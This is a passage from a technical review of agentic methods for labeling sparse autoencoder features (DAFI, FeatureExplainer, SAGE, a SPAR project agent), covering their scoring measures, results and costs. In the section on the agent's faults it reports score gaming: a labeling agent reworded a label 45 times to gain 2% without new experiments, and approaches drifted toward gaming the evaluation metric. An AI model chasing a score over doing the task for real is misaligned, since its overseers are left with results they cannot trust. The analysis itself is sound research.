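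All the French labels also kept the original label's reference to technology and troubleshooting, a weakness that the ranking didn't reveal. That reference is wrong if informal French alone activates the feature, which the agent could check by testing an informal French sentence about cooking.

### Whether refined labels beat one-shot labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando started each feature with a one-shot label, ran four rounds of refinement with the same language model, and ranked all the labels together. A refined label came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-shot baseline.

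These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because refinement had four labels in each comparison and the baseline had one. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, each would come first a fifth of the time, so a refined label would win 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%. Claude's 83.3% is 50 wins out of 60, compared with 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's result is well below 80%.

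The breakdown by round makes this clearer. Each row gives the percentage of features for which each label came first.

| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
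| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

A chi-square test can't distinguish the Claude row or either Gemini row from an even five-way split. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label wins far more often than any single refined label, and the label from the first round of refinement wins less than half as often as it would by chance. The table doesn't support Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's remark that improvement tends to appear within the first round or two, since the wins are spread over all four rounds.

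The 80% figure is only a rough standard, because the scores probably don't vary independently. The refined labels for a feature are often similar, as the French ones are, so they tend to score well or badly together. If they were no better or worse than the one-shot label, the best of four similar labels would therefore beat it somewhat less than 80% of the time. So the Claude and Gemini results could reflect a modest improvement, and the GPT-4o mini labels might be no worse than the baseline. A better experiment would compare the one-shot label with only the final refined label, so that each would win 50% of the time by chance. It could also compare five refined labels with the best of five one-shot labels, to test whether feedback helps more than extra attempts alone.

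Choi and colleagues showed that extra attempts alone can raise scores considerably, by writing many labels per neuron and keeping the best. Extra attempts may also explain some of the gains in *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which studied neurons in three models. Its system splits a neuron's description into separate conditions, groups them by meaning, and refines one label per group. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma and Qwen models. Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 and leveled off after about five rounds.

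Each of those rounds generates eight candidates, so the system may try 40 labels for each meaning. It keeps the one with the highest predicted correlation. Improvement is measured by comparing this label with the single label the system had before refinement, so some improvement would appear even if the refinements were random rewordings.

Some of the evidence for FeatureExplainer doesn't depend on a ranking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on 14 neurons in a small model trained on Python code. The model's sparse weights make its neurons easier to interpret. Predictions based on the agent's hypotheses about whether test prompts would activate a neuron were 75% accurate on average, and better than chance for 12 of the 14 neurons. Accuracy was 100% for a neuron that tracks try/except blocks and only 69% for one that tracks class definitions.

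The agent can also steer a feature to check its effect on the output, although the result doesn't affect the ranking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used steering to check a label about Spanish and Hispanic language and culture. Without steering, Gemma 2 continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With the feature turned up, it wrote about Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica.

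### DAFI's three hypotheses

In DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), Liu and colleagues include a feature's effect on the model's output in its label. The agent writes three hypotheses for each feature: one about the text that activates it, one about the tokens it promotes, and a functional one about how the two are connected. The agent scores each hypothesis separately, so it can tell which one needs work.

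The input score is the most useful of the three for ordinary labels, because it penalizes both kinds of mistake that the "stop" labels illustrate. A language model reads the input hypothesis and writes two sets of text. The set P contains prompts that should activate the feature, and the set B contains boundary prompts, which are close in meaning but outside the hypothesis. With f(x) as the activation on prompt x and τ as a threshold, the two parts of the score are

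Act = share of prompts in P with f(x) > τ

Bnd = share of prompts in B with f(x) ≤ τ

and the input score is their harmonic mean:

S = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

If a label is too broad, many of the prompts in P won't activate the feature, and Act falls. If it is too narrow, some of the boundary prompts will activate the feature, and Bnd falls. The harmonic mean stays low unless both Act and Bnd are high. A hypothesis passes only if each is at least 0.8.

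Here is how the "stop" labels might score with five prompts in each set. The results are invented.

| Label | Act | Bnd | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.33 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.89 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

The broad label clearly fails because most sentences with "stop" don't contain a negation. The narrow label loses some points because one boundary prompt contains "won't stop", but it still passes. If the language model hadn't included "won't", the narrow label would have scored 1.00. The score depends on the quality of the boundary prompts, and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes both the hypotheses and the prompts. If it misses a possibility when writing the label, it may well miss it when testing the label too.

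Real scores may be about as coarse as these. Raising the pass mark from 0.7 to 0.8 didn't change how many features passed, which would make sense if each set had about five prompts.

For the output score, DAFI turns the feature up in text where it already fires and records which tokens become more or less likely. A language model then decides which of these tokens fit the output hypothesis. If Δ is the change in a token's score, then

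S_out = (Σ Δ over promoted tokens that fit − Σ |Δ| over suppressed tokens that fit) / Σ Δ over all promoted tokens

Suppose the feature promotes "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "paw" by 1, and suppresses "fierce" by 1. The hypothesis "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same two but loses 1 for also covering "fierce", so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Liu and colleagues added this penalty after an earlier version proved easy to game. That version only counted how many promoted tokens a hypothesis covered, and a vague hypothesis could cover them all.

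The functional score is a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. A hypothesis passes if its output score is at least 0.5 or its functional score is at least 4.

The agent has up to ten rounds to get all three hypotheses to pass. It changes only the smallest part that could explain a failure, so a failed output hypothesis doesn't require new input tests. If positive prompts don't activate the feature, the agent narrows the input hypothesis to the tokens that do. If the output score is low, it can look at more tokens, steer in different text, or reword the hypothesis. It can also collect new activating examples without a corpus scan.

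When boundary prompts activate the feature, Liu and colleagues prescribe adding explicit exclusions to the hypothesis and writing harder boundary prompts. This is odd, because if a feature fires on text that the label leaves out, the label is probably too narrow and should be broadened. New exclusions could still raise the score, because they change which boundary prompts the language model writes next.

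In one successful case, the first hypothesis for a feature in layer 18 failed every test because it mixed the idea of adding with words about supplements. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed it to words in several languages for adding or having been added, including "append" and "bolt on" but not "extra" or "supplementary". The final input score was 1.00, the output score 0.93, and the functional score 5.

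### How DAFI compared with other methods

Liu and colleagues ran the agent on 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Only 20 passed all three tests with their first hypotheses, while 200 passed after refinement. The agent used an average of 2.9 rounds, and eight features reached the limit of ten.

No other method produces all three hypotheses, so they compared the input side with SAGE and the output side with TokenChange. TokenChange, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, labels a feature by the tokens it makes more likely on random prompts. They also gave the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with and without a restricted token budget.

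| Method | Features | Input score (%) | Output score (%) | Functional score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3 | – | – |
| TokenChange | 100 | – | 27.8 | – |
| Claude Code, restricted | 25 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Code, unrestricted | 25 | 94.0 | 54.8 | 4.0 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4 | 66.7 | 4.0 |

Part of DAFI's 13.1-point lead over SAGE is unrelated to refinement. DAFI's first hypotheses, written from Neuronpedia's examples, already scored 82.1. The prompt for them includes an instruction to state explicit exclusions, which suit a test that uses boundary prompts. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for different measures.

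In the two parts of SAGE's score, text that matched its labels activated the feature 84.6% of the time, but only 72.8% of the boundary prompts left it inactive. Features therefore often fired on text just outside what the labels described. We would expect this if some labels were too narrow, which is the mistake that generative accuracy can't detect.

The comparison with TokenChange is also uneven. TokenChange produces one description from random prompts, without feedback. DAFI steers the feature in text that activates it, as the output score does, and then uses that score to revise its description. Refinement raised DAFI's average output score across all 250 features from 32.5% to 69.5%, which shows that an agent can improve a description when it sees the promoted tokens and a score.

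Unrestricted Claude Code got a higher input score than DAFI and the same functional score. All three of its hypotheses passed for 19 of 25 features (76%), close to DAFI's 80% on a larger set. A general coding agent with the same tools and instructions about the pass marks seems to work nearly as well, although it needs far more tokens. DAFI's specialized design may therefore improve efficiency more than quality.

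### Checking the scores with a second model and with people

DAFI revises its hypotheses to improve their scores and keeps the best round. Liu and colleagues report the same scores that were used to choose that round. With noisy tests, these scores are too high on average, because a round that scored well by luck is more likely to be kept. Scoring each final hypothesis again on newly written prompts would remove this bias.

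To check whether the scores depend on the model that judges them, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rescore the output and functional hypotheses from the same evidence, without seeing DeepSeek's scores. The two models agreed on whether a hypothesis passed in 87.1% of cases for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.65. The agreement on functional scores isn't a very firm basis for a pass mark, and the results are sensitive to where that mark is set. If the functional hypothesis needs a 5 instead of a 4, the share of features that pass all three tests drops from 80% to 16.4%.

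In the human check, two researchers rated the functional hypotheses for 40 features without seeing the scores or each other's ratings. Their pass decisions matched DAFI's for 38 and 37 of the 40, and their ratings correlated with the functional score at 0.81 and 0.78. This agreement is strong, but both raters co-wrote the paper, and they judged whether the proposed connection was plausible given the evidence. That is an easier question than whether the label would predict the feature's behavior on new text.

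Neither check covers the input score. That score has less need of a check, because the activations are measured directly and no judge decides whether a prompt succeeded. But nobody tested whether a different model would write harder boundary prompts, which could lower the scores considerably.

A steering experiment provides evidence beyond DAFI's own scores. AxBench, a steering benchmark, pairs concepts with features that should make a model write about them. Liu and colleagues used DAFI's hypotheses and scores to predict which of 500 such features would steer Gemma-2-2B well, then compared the results at different levels of filter strictness. Overall, steering scores were 23.2% higher than without a filter and 30.5% higher than with an existing filter based on output effects. The existing filter did worse than no filter in this setting, so the first comparison is more meaningful. The absolute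 improvement is small because the unfiltered average was only 0.14, but it suggests that the hypotheses contain information useful for another task.

### Features whose inputs and outputs differ

For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and output hypotheses passed. A language model sorted these features by how the two hypotheses were related, and the researchers reviewed the results. Of these features, 29.3% promoted the same concept that activated them, such as a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". Another 63.7% promoted a different but related concept. One of these responds to text about tourism and promotes destination names, including Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7% had no clear connection between what activated them and what they promoted. For example, one responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and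 "enquiry".

These shares fit Gur-Arieh and colleagues' earlier finding that only 41 of 100 pairs of input and output labels were similar. The exact numbers depend on where raters draw the line between the same concept and a related one, and the two human raters chose the same category for only 70% of the features they examined. Even so, an agent that only tests what activates a feature will often produce a correct label that poorly predicts what steering the feature would do.

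### Skills that carry over between features

SAGE and FeatureExplainer start every investigation from scratch. DAFI saves successful revisions as "case skills" and turns repeated patterns into general skills. On later features, it consults these skills when deciding how to word a hypothesis, which text to steer in, and which steps to repeat after a failure.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of these skills by letting DAFI build them up on 120 features and testing it after every 20 on the same 50 held-out features. The number of held-out features that passed all three tests rose from 29 (58%) to 46 (92%), and most of the gain came within the first 20 training features. The average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. The skills also complicate the comparison with SAGE, because the 100 features compared came from the pool on which DAFI had been building and using skills.

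The held-out features were scored with the same method used in training, so a higher pass rate could mean that the skill helps the agent understand features better, or that it helps the agent write hypotheses and choose steering text that this particular scorer rates highly. The result would be easier to interpret if Liu and colleagues had also measured the labels' detection scores before and after training.

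Skills from Gemma also improved scores on a different model and dictionary, in a test of 100 features from Qwen3-1.7B. Compared with a version that started without skills, the version with them raised the input score from 75.3 to 80.5%, the output score from 41.7 to 49.0%, and the functional score from 3.1 to 3.4. The skills are therefore useful beyond Gemma, but the scores remained well below those on Gemma. In layer 7, prompts that should have activated the feature did so only 57% of the time with the skills, compared with 54% without them.

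## A test in which the agent did not beat the pipeline

SAGE, FeatureExplainer and DAFI all beat one-shot labels on measures that their designers chose. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the Fall 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), judged their agent mainly on the scores that Delphi's users rely on, and it scored slightly below Delphi. They also asked human experts to label the same features, and the experts scored far below both. The agent's result alone would be a reason to doubt that investigation is worth the extra effort, but the experts' low scores are a reason to doubt the scoring itself.

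### What was wrong with 19 of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had written the labels. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit in one or two short sentences, hold up in edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria. They then gave their agent tools suited to each kind of failure.

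| Failure | Labels | Example | Tools for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that missed a paragraph-break pattern | Test sentences, weaker activations, non-activating passages |
| Output-centric feature described by its inputs | 7 | A feature that anticipates words about applications | Promoted tokens, steering |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" | Scoring a label, then revising it |
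| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and times where 14 were enough | Saving findings and recalling them before writing |

Only two of the labels counted in the 38% failure rate were factually wrong, and three were correct but unpleasant to read. Delphi's explainer never receives the tokens that a feature promotes, so it had little chance of avoiding the seven output-centric failures. With only 50 features tested, the true failure rate for this dictionary could plausibly be from 26% to 52%.

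The rate also isn't comparable with the 5 to 9% of labels that Kim and colleagues' experts blamed on the explainer, because the categories differed. Their scheme lacked this audit's category for output-centric features and had one for features with no clear pattern, which this audit did not.

### What the agent could do

The most useful tool let the agent test a hypothesis on positive and negative sentences the agent wrote, on matched pairs that differed only in the hypothesized element, and on edge cases meant to disprove the hypothesis. For one feature that seemed to be about the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. These didn't activate the feature, which turned out to concern recorded evidence.

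The tool searched for a useful steering strength by measuring how much steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities. The best strengths were around 2 to 3, and higher ones produced gibberish. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving the agent a programming notebook with full access to the model, but chose fixed tools because they cost less and left a record that people could read.

In runs on features where Delphi had failed, the agent sometimes did clearly better. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. The agent also found the paragraph-break pattern in the table above. These successes are hand-picked, but they are the kind of correction that the second stage of a hybrid system would be meant to make.

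### The scores

The main comparison covered 27 features that had a label from each source. Haiku did all the scoring that needed a language model.

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

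Delphi's lead of 2.2 points is too small to mean much, especially since each method scored higher on 13 features. The two methods' scores were also correlated across features (0.81). Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that the two write in similar styles. That may be true, but the correlation would also be high if some features were easier to label than others.

Surprisingly, the human labels scored not much better than guessing on detection and fuzzing, even though they were written by interpretability researchers who could type in their own prompts and steer the model. The person who labeled 100 features for Paulo and colleagues had matched two large models on fuzzing, so people can evidently write labels that score well. Something about these particular labels must have lowered their scores.

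### Why careful labels scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer gives higher scores to broad, simple labels than to accurate ones with qualifications. A feature's strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, but the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, look much noisier. An expert who tries to account for the weaker activations writes a longer label that is harder to use for sorting passages.

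One feature fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label scored 59%. It also covered "thus far" and "to date", and specified that the feature fires on "so", "thus" and "to" within those phrases.

A reader who applied both labels correctly could hardly produce this gap. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so the expert's label could score this much lower only if a large share of the non-activating passages contained "thus far" or "to date", and neither phrase is common. It seems more likely that Haiku misread the label and looked for "so", "thus" and "to" as separate words. Since most passages of any length contain "to", Haiku would then have accepted nearly all of them, giving a score close to 50%. If so, the wording lowered the expert's score, and a plain list of the three phrases might have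 scored as well as Delphi's label.

The feature related to applications has a different problem. The expert labeled it as anticipating a next token about applications, and this label scored 55%. Delphi's label described the text where the feature fires and scored 85.5%. Detection measures how well a label predicts whether the feature fires in a passage, and a label about the next token is little help with that. Parkhamchuk and Payne count Delphi's label as wrong, but a label that predicts activations that well is hardly useless. It would be the better one for finding passages where the feature fires, though someone planning to steer with the feature would want the expert's.

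A third label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. These scores would be surprisingly low on a balanced test, where a scorer that never applied the label would get 50%. They would be less surprising if most of the test passages activated the feature. With EleutherAI's original split of 50 activating passages and 20 others, the same scorer would get 29%.

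On the embedding test, where no language model has to apply the label, the experts were only 1.6 points behind Delphi. So the experts' labels were about the right subjects, and nearly all of their losses came when Haiku had to apply them.

Broad labels don't always score well either. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing for one feature, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68% for another. Labels seem to score well when they are easy to apply, and broad labels are easy to apply only when the feature has a clean pattern.

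The argument that the experts' labels were better has a gap. The experts wrote the labels to satisfy the five criteria, so it isn't surprising that the labels did. A stronger test would ask people to predict a feature's activations on new text from each label, without telling them where the label came from.

### How high the scores could go

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected that all three methods were close to a ceiling that depended on the feature. They sorted the 27 features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The "best" column below shows the average of the highest scores any of the three methods achieved on each feature.

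| Token concentration | Features | Best | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

A system that ran all three methods on each of the 27 features and kept the best score would average 85.5%, only 1.7 points more than Delphi alone.

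The best score falls as activation spreads over more tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the score, since absorption and polysemanticity leave many of them without a clean one-sentence description. That is plausible for the spread-out features, but it can't be the main reason for the experts' low scores, because their labels got only 70% on the most concentrated features, where both automated methods got about 90%.

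High concentration doesn't make a feature safe to ignore, either. The "stop" feature would have a concentration of 1, but its broad label would still be wrong.

The actual ceiling may also be higher than the measured one. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote a simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of that win may be luck, since van der Ben and colleagues found that scores change a lot when new passages are drawn.

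### The agent's own faults

The script's success reflects poorly on the agent, which could also score its labels as it worked. In one run, the agent looked up a feature's data, guessed that the feature was polysemantic, and tested four theories over five rounds. It then reworded its label 45 times without running another experiment, trying to gain 2%, or two answers on a test of 100 passages.

The agent also lost track of its findings. Runs were 60,000 to 350,000 tokens long, and the final label often left out early observations. The tools for saving and recalling findings helped. In several runs the agent reached a correct label partway through and then changed it to a worse one. In others it kept adjusting a bad hypothesis when it should have started again.

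DAFI has simple protections against some of these faults. When a revision improves one score and weakens another, Liu and colleagues have the agent go back to its best earlier version. When the agent stops making progress, it has to try another kind of repair or stop. A rule like the second one would have ended the 45 rewordings early.

The agent rarely used its steering tool, a problem that better memory wouldn't fix. Parkhamchuk and Payne built the tool for output-centric features, which they estimate make up about 15% of those they examined, but knowing what a feature promotes doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. As they revised the agent's instructions over several versions, its labels also drifted toward Delphi's style, since that style scored well. DAFI scores its agent's output hypothesis separately, which gives the agent a reason to steer.

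### A weak agent or a weak measure

The agent may have failed to beat Delphi because it was bad at investigating, or because the measure couldn't reflect better labels. Both explanations seem partly true. The measure better explains the experts' results, mainly because of the "so far" label and the low scores on concentrated features. It doesn't excuse the agent's failure, because the script scored higher on the same measure. The agent also made some errors that would be errors under any measure, such as abandoning a correct label.

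A few experiments could separate the two explanations:

- **Score the audit.** If the 19 labels that failed the audit score about as well as the 31 that passed, the scores can't detect the failures the agent was built to fix. This needs no new labels.
- **Change the agent and keep the test.** If a stronger model running the same loop scores much higher, the original agent was the limit. If nothing changes, the measure becomes the likelier culprit.
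- **Change the scorer and keep the labels.** If a stronger model or a person can use the experts' labels to predict activations, Haiku's reading was the problem.
- **Use harder passages.** If the experts overtake Delphi when the non-activating passages are near misses, the original test was too easy on broad labels.

For the last of these, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a suitable test, discrimination scoring. The test finds the features that most often fire on the same text as the one being labeled. For each, it draws pairs of passages that should distinguish that feature from the labeled one. A judge rates how well the label fits each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the right passage gets the higher rating, so a label that fits both features equally well does not raise it.

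The same work suggests correcting a label's detection score by dividing it by the number of features that share the label, which needs no new model calls. In one set of annotations, this would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. That seems too harsh as a measure of accuracy, since a label doesn't become less true when another feature shares it, but it would quickly find labels that are too general to identify a feature.

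### Why other studies found gains

The conflict with the earlier results shrinks once we compare what each test asks.

| Test | What it asks of a label | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and fuzzing, as used here | Can a model use it to sort stored passages and check marked tokens? | Labels that are too broad, effects on the output |
| SAGE's generative accuracy | Does new text written from it activate the feature? | Labels that are too narrow |
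| SAGE's predictive accuracy | Can a model predict each token's activation from it? | Effects on the output |
| FeatureExplainer's ranking | Does it beat the agent's other labels on average over seven measures? | How much better it is |
| DAFI's input score | Does matching text activate the feature, and do near misses leave it inactive? | Near misses that the model didn't think of |

SAGE is the closest comparison because Han and colleagues tested it on the same family of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, three layers later. Generative accuracy there doubled from 0.28 to 0.56, but predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. So even in a study that favors agents, the agent gained little when the test was to predict activations on stored text. With only ten features tested in that layer, a rise of 0.03 is hard to distinguish from no change.

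Generation tests penalize broad labels more, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but text written from that label did not activate it. Another feature was labeled as third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. An agent that writes its own test sentences would soon notice either problem, and its corrected label would score better on a generation test.

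So the studies are compatible with agents being good at narrowing labels. Detection and fuzzing reward this only a little, and generation tests may reward it too much. Part of every reported gain may also come from an agent optimizing for the measure later used to evaluate its work. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's own project, every approach they tried moved toward gaming the score. Of these tests, DAFI's input score treats both kinds of mistake most fairly, but nobody has used it on the 27 features.

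### Which features seem worth an investigation

The evidence from this study is thin. It covers 27 features from one layer of one small model, and a single small language model both wrote and judged the automatic labels. A stronger investigator might do better, and another layer might have more or fewer output-centric features.

The test also didn't include the hybrid design, in which an agent gets only the features with doubtful labels. Most of Delphi's labels passed the audit, so the agent had little to improve on most features. Only nine of the 50 labels (18%) had faults that could be expected to show up in detection and fuzzing scores, namely the wrong scope or wrong facts. If an agent gained ten points on each of those nine features and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 1.8 points, less than the difference treated here as a tie.

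Labels with the wrong scope or wrong facts are the best candidates for follow-up, because a few well-chosen sentences can expose the error and the agent has fixed such labels before. Output-centric features are also good candidates, provided the agent has to steer and gets credit for what it learns. A list of promoted tokens takes very little compute, so it makes sense to check it first. The unclear labels don't need an investigation, since a single call asking for a shorter version would probably fix them.

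The case for investigating features with spread-out activations is weaker. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest investigating them because their scores are lowest, but a low score may just mean that there is no pattern to find. But *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that its agents predicted the activations of hard-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. They also explained one opaque feature as firing on tokens that express conceptual parallelism. If the researchers picked features whose one-shot labels had scored badly, some of that gain could be regression to the mean. Still, a short investigation with a firm limit seems reasonable for a spread-out feature that matters to someone's question, and hard to justify for the rest.

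## Cost and throughput

A hybrid system pays for a scan of a body of text, a label for every feature, and an investigation of each feature it escalates. For a dictionary of N features, the total is

C = S + N·ℓ + N·e·a

where S is the cost of the scan, ℓ the cost of writing and scoring one label, e the escalation rate, and a the average cost of an investigation. S appears only once because one pass over the text serves every feature. Published figures put ℓ anywhere from under a tenth of a cent to 12 cents, and a from under a cent to $1.70, so the same design can be cheap or very expensive. Prices also change quickly, so the figures below come with their models and dates.

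### The scan

Paulo and colleagues don't report what their ten-million-token scan cost, but we can estimate it. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running ten million tokens through the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 9B takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in half an hour. Encoding one layer's activations with a 131,000-feature SAE adds about 5% to the compute. Storing the results takes more time, but at a few dollars per GPU-hour, S should still be tens of dollars at most. Parkhamchuk and Payne scanned three times as much text with a model less than a third as large, so their scan needed about the same compute.

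### Scoring costs more than writing

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The Llama 3.1 estimate is about $0.0009 per feature.

These totals seem to leave out most of the scoring. EleutherAI lists prices of $3,400 per million features for writing labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $2,540 for scoring them on five passages each. At those prices, 1.5 million features would cost about $8,900, close to the quoted total. But EleutherAI's full detection test uses 70 passages per feature, which would raise the scoring cost to about $35,600 per million features, about ten times the cost of writing the labels.

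Paulo and colleagues' 2025 estimates assume 100 test passages per feature. The table converts them to prices per million features.

| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

Researchers who use a closed model have to simulate one token at a time, because the faster method needs probabilities that the providers don't share.

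Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the labels costs $200 per million features, which looks low. Their scoring estimates imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens. At that price, the 40 passages in each labeling prompt alone would cost about $440 per million features. But even at ten times their estimate, labeling would cost much less than the $12,640 for detection and fuzzing with Llama.

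Prompt caching and embedding scores can both reduce the cost of scoring. About 70% of the input tokens for detection and fuzzing can be cached, because the prompts repeat the same instructions and worked examples. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, input costs would fall by nearly two thirds. The table does not include this saving. Embedding scores cost only about $500 per million features, but they are a weaker guide to quality. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.59 with detection scores and 0.32 with embedding scores.

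A specialized scorer can also reduce costs. In October 2026, Chen estimated that detection with the commercial model Jev would cost $58 per 100,000 features at 100 passages each, a tenth of the Llama estimate. Jev's balanced accuracy on detection was 0.80 for 50 GPT-2 features. But Chen took the Llama estimate from Paulo and colleagues, and Llama may have become cheaper. Jev's cost advantage is smaller for simulation, at $931 against $3,600 per 100,000 features. Each token needs its own question with the rating scale attached, so Jev reads about 69 tokens to score one, even with the simplest scale.

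### Selecting before labeling

A team with one narrow question can avoid labeling most of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly in one language. They measured how often each of about two million features fired on text in 15 languages, and kept those that fired often in one language and less than half as often in every other. They labeled and scored only the 540 features that passed, using Paulo and colleagues' tools.

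A label with both scores costs about 12 cents, based on Paulo and colleagues' prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus EleutherAI's price for writing. At that rate, labeling 540 features would cost about $65, and labeling all two million about $240,000. The selection step used only 40,000 to 120,000 tokens of text per language.

The disadvantage is that the other two million features still have no labels, so the next person with a question has to start again. Bulk labeling makes more sense when many people will search the same dictionary or when nobody knows yet what the questions will be.

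### What an investigation costs

| Agent | Model that runs it | Tokens per feature | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureExplainer | GPT-4o mini | 16,867 | $0.0061 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60,000 to 350,000 | $0.39 to $1.70 |
| DAFI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 758,000 | Not reported |
| SAGE, as run by Liu and colleagues | Not stated | 796,000 | Not reported |
| Claude Code, restricted | Not stated | 3.1 million | Not reported |
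| Claude Code, unrestricted | Not stated | 13.3 million | Not reported |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured FeatureExplainer on 26 features. A one-shot label used one call and 727 tokens and cost $0.0002. The agent used 13 calls and 23 times as many tokens, but cost 34 times as much, probably because a larger share of its tokens were output tokens, which cost four times as much as input tokens.

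They also estimate that the agent would cost less than 13 cents per feature even with a frontier model, which is probably too low. They estimated $0.0019 per feature for GPT-4o mini but measured $0.0061, more than three times as much. If their other estimates are off by the same factor, GPT-5.4 would cost about 41 cents per feature instead of 12. That is close to the bottom of Parkhamchuk and Payne's range.

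Token counts from different agents are hard to compare because some agents re-send their whole history with every call, so the same text is counted many times. If each of 20 calls adds 3,000 tokens, the final transcript has 60,000 tokens, but the model has processed 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630,000. Caching lowers the price of the repeated tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

Liu and colleagues give only token counts for DAFI. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, DAFI would cost 76 cents per feature and unrestricted Claude Code $13.30. All three of DAFI's hypotheses passed for 80% of features, so it used roughly 950,000 tokens per success, compared with 760,000 per attempt.

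### The break-even escalation rate

Agents cost as much as labeling when N·e·a = N·ℓ. The escalation rate at that point is

e* = ℓ / a

The size of the dictionary cancels out. The table uses the low and high ends of Parkhamchuk and Payne's range for a.

| How the labels are made | ℓ | e* at $0.39 | e* at $1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, little scoring (2024) | $0.0009 | 0.22% | 0.05% |
| Llama 70B, detection and fuzzing on 100 passages (2025) | $0.013 | 3.3% | 0.76% |
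| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same tests (2025) | $0.12 | 31% | 7.1% |

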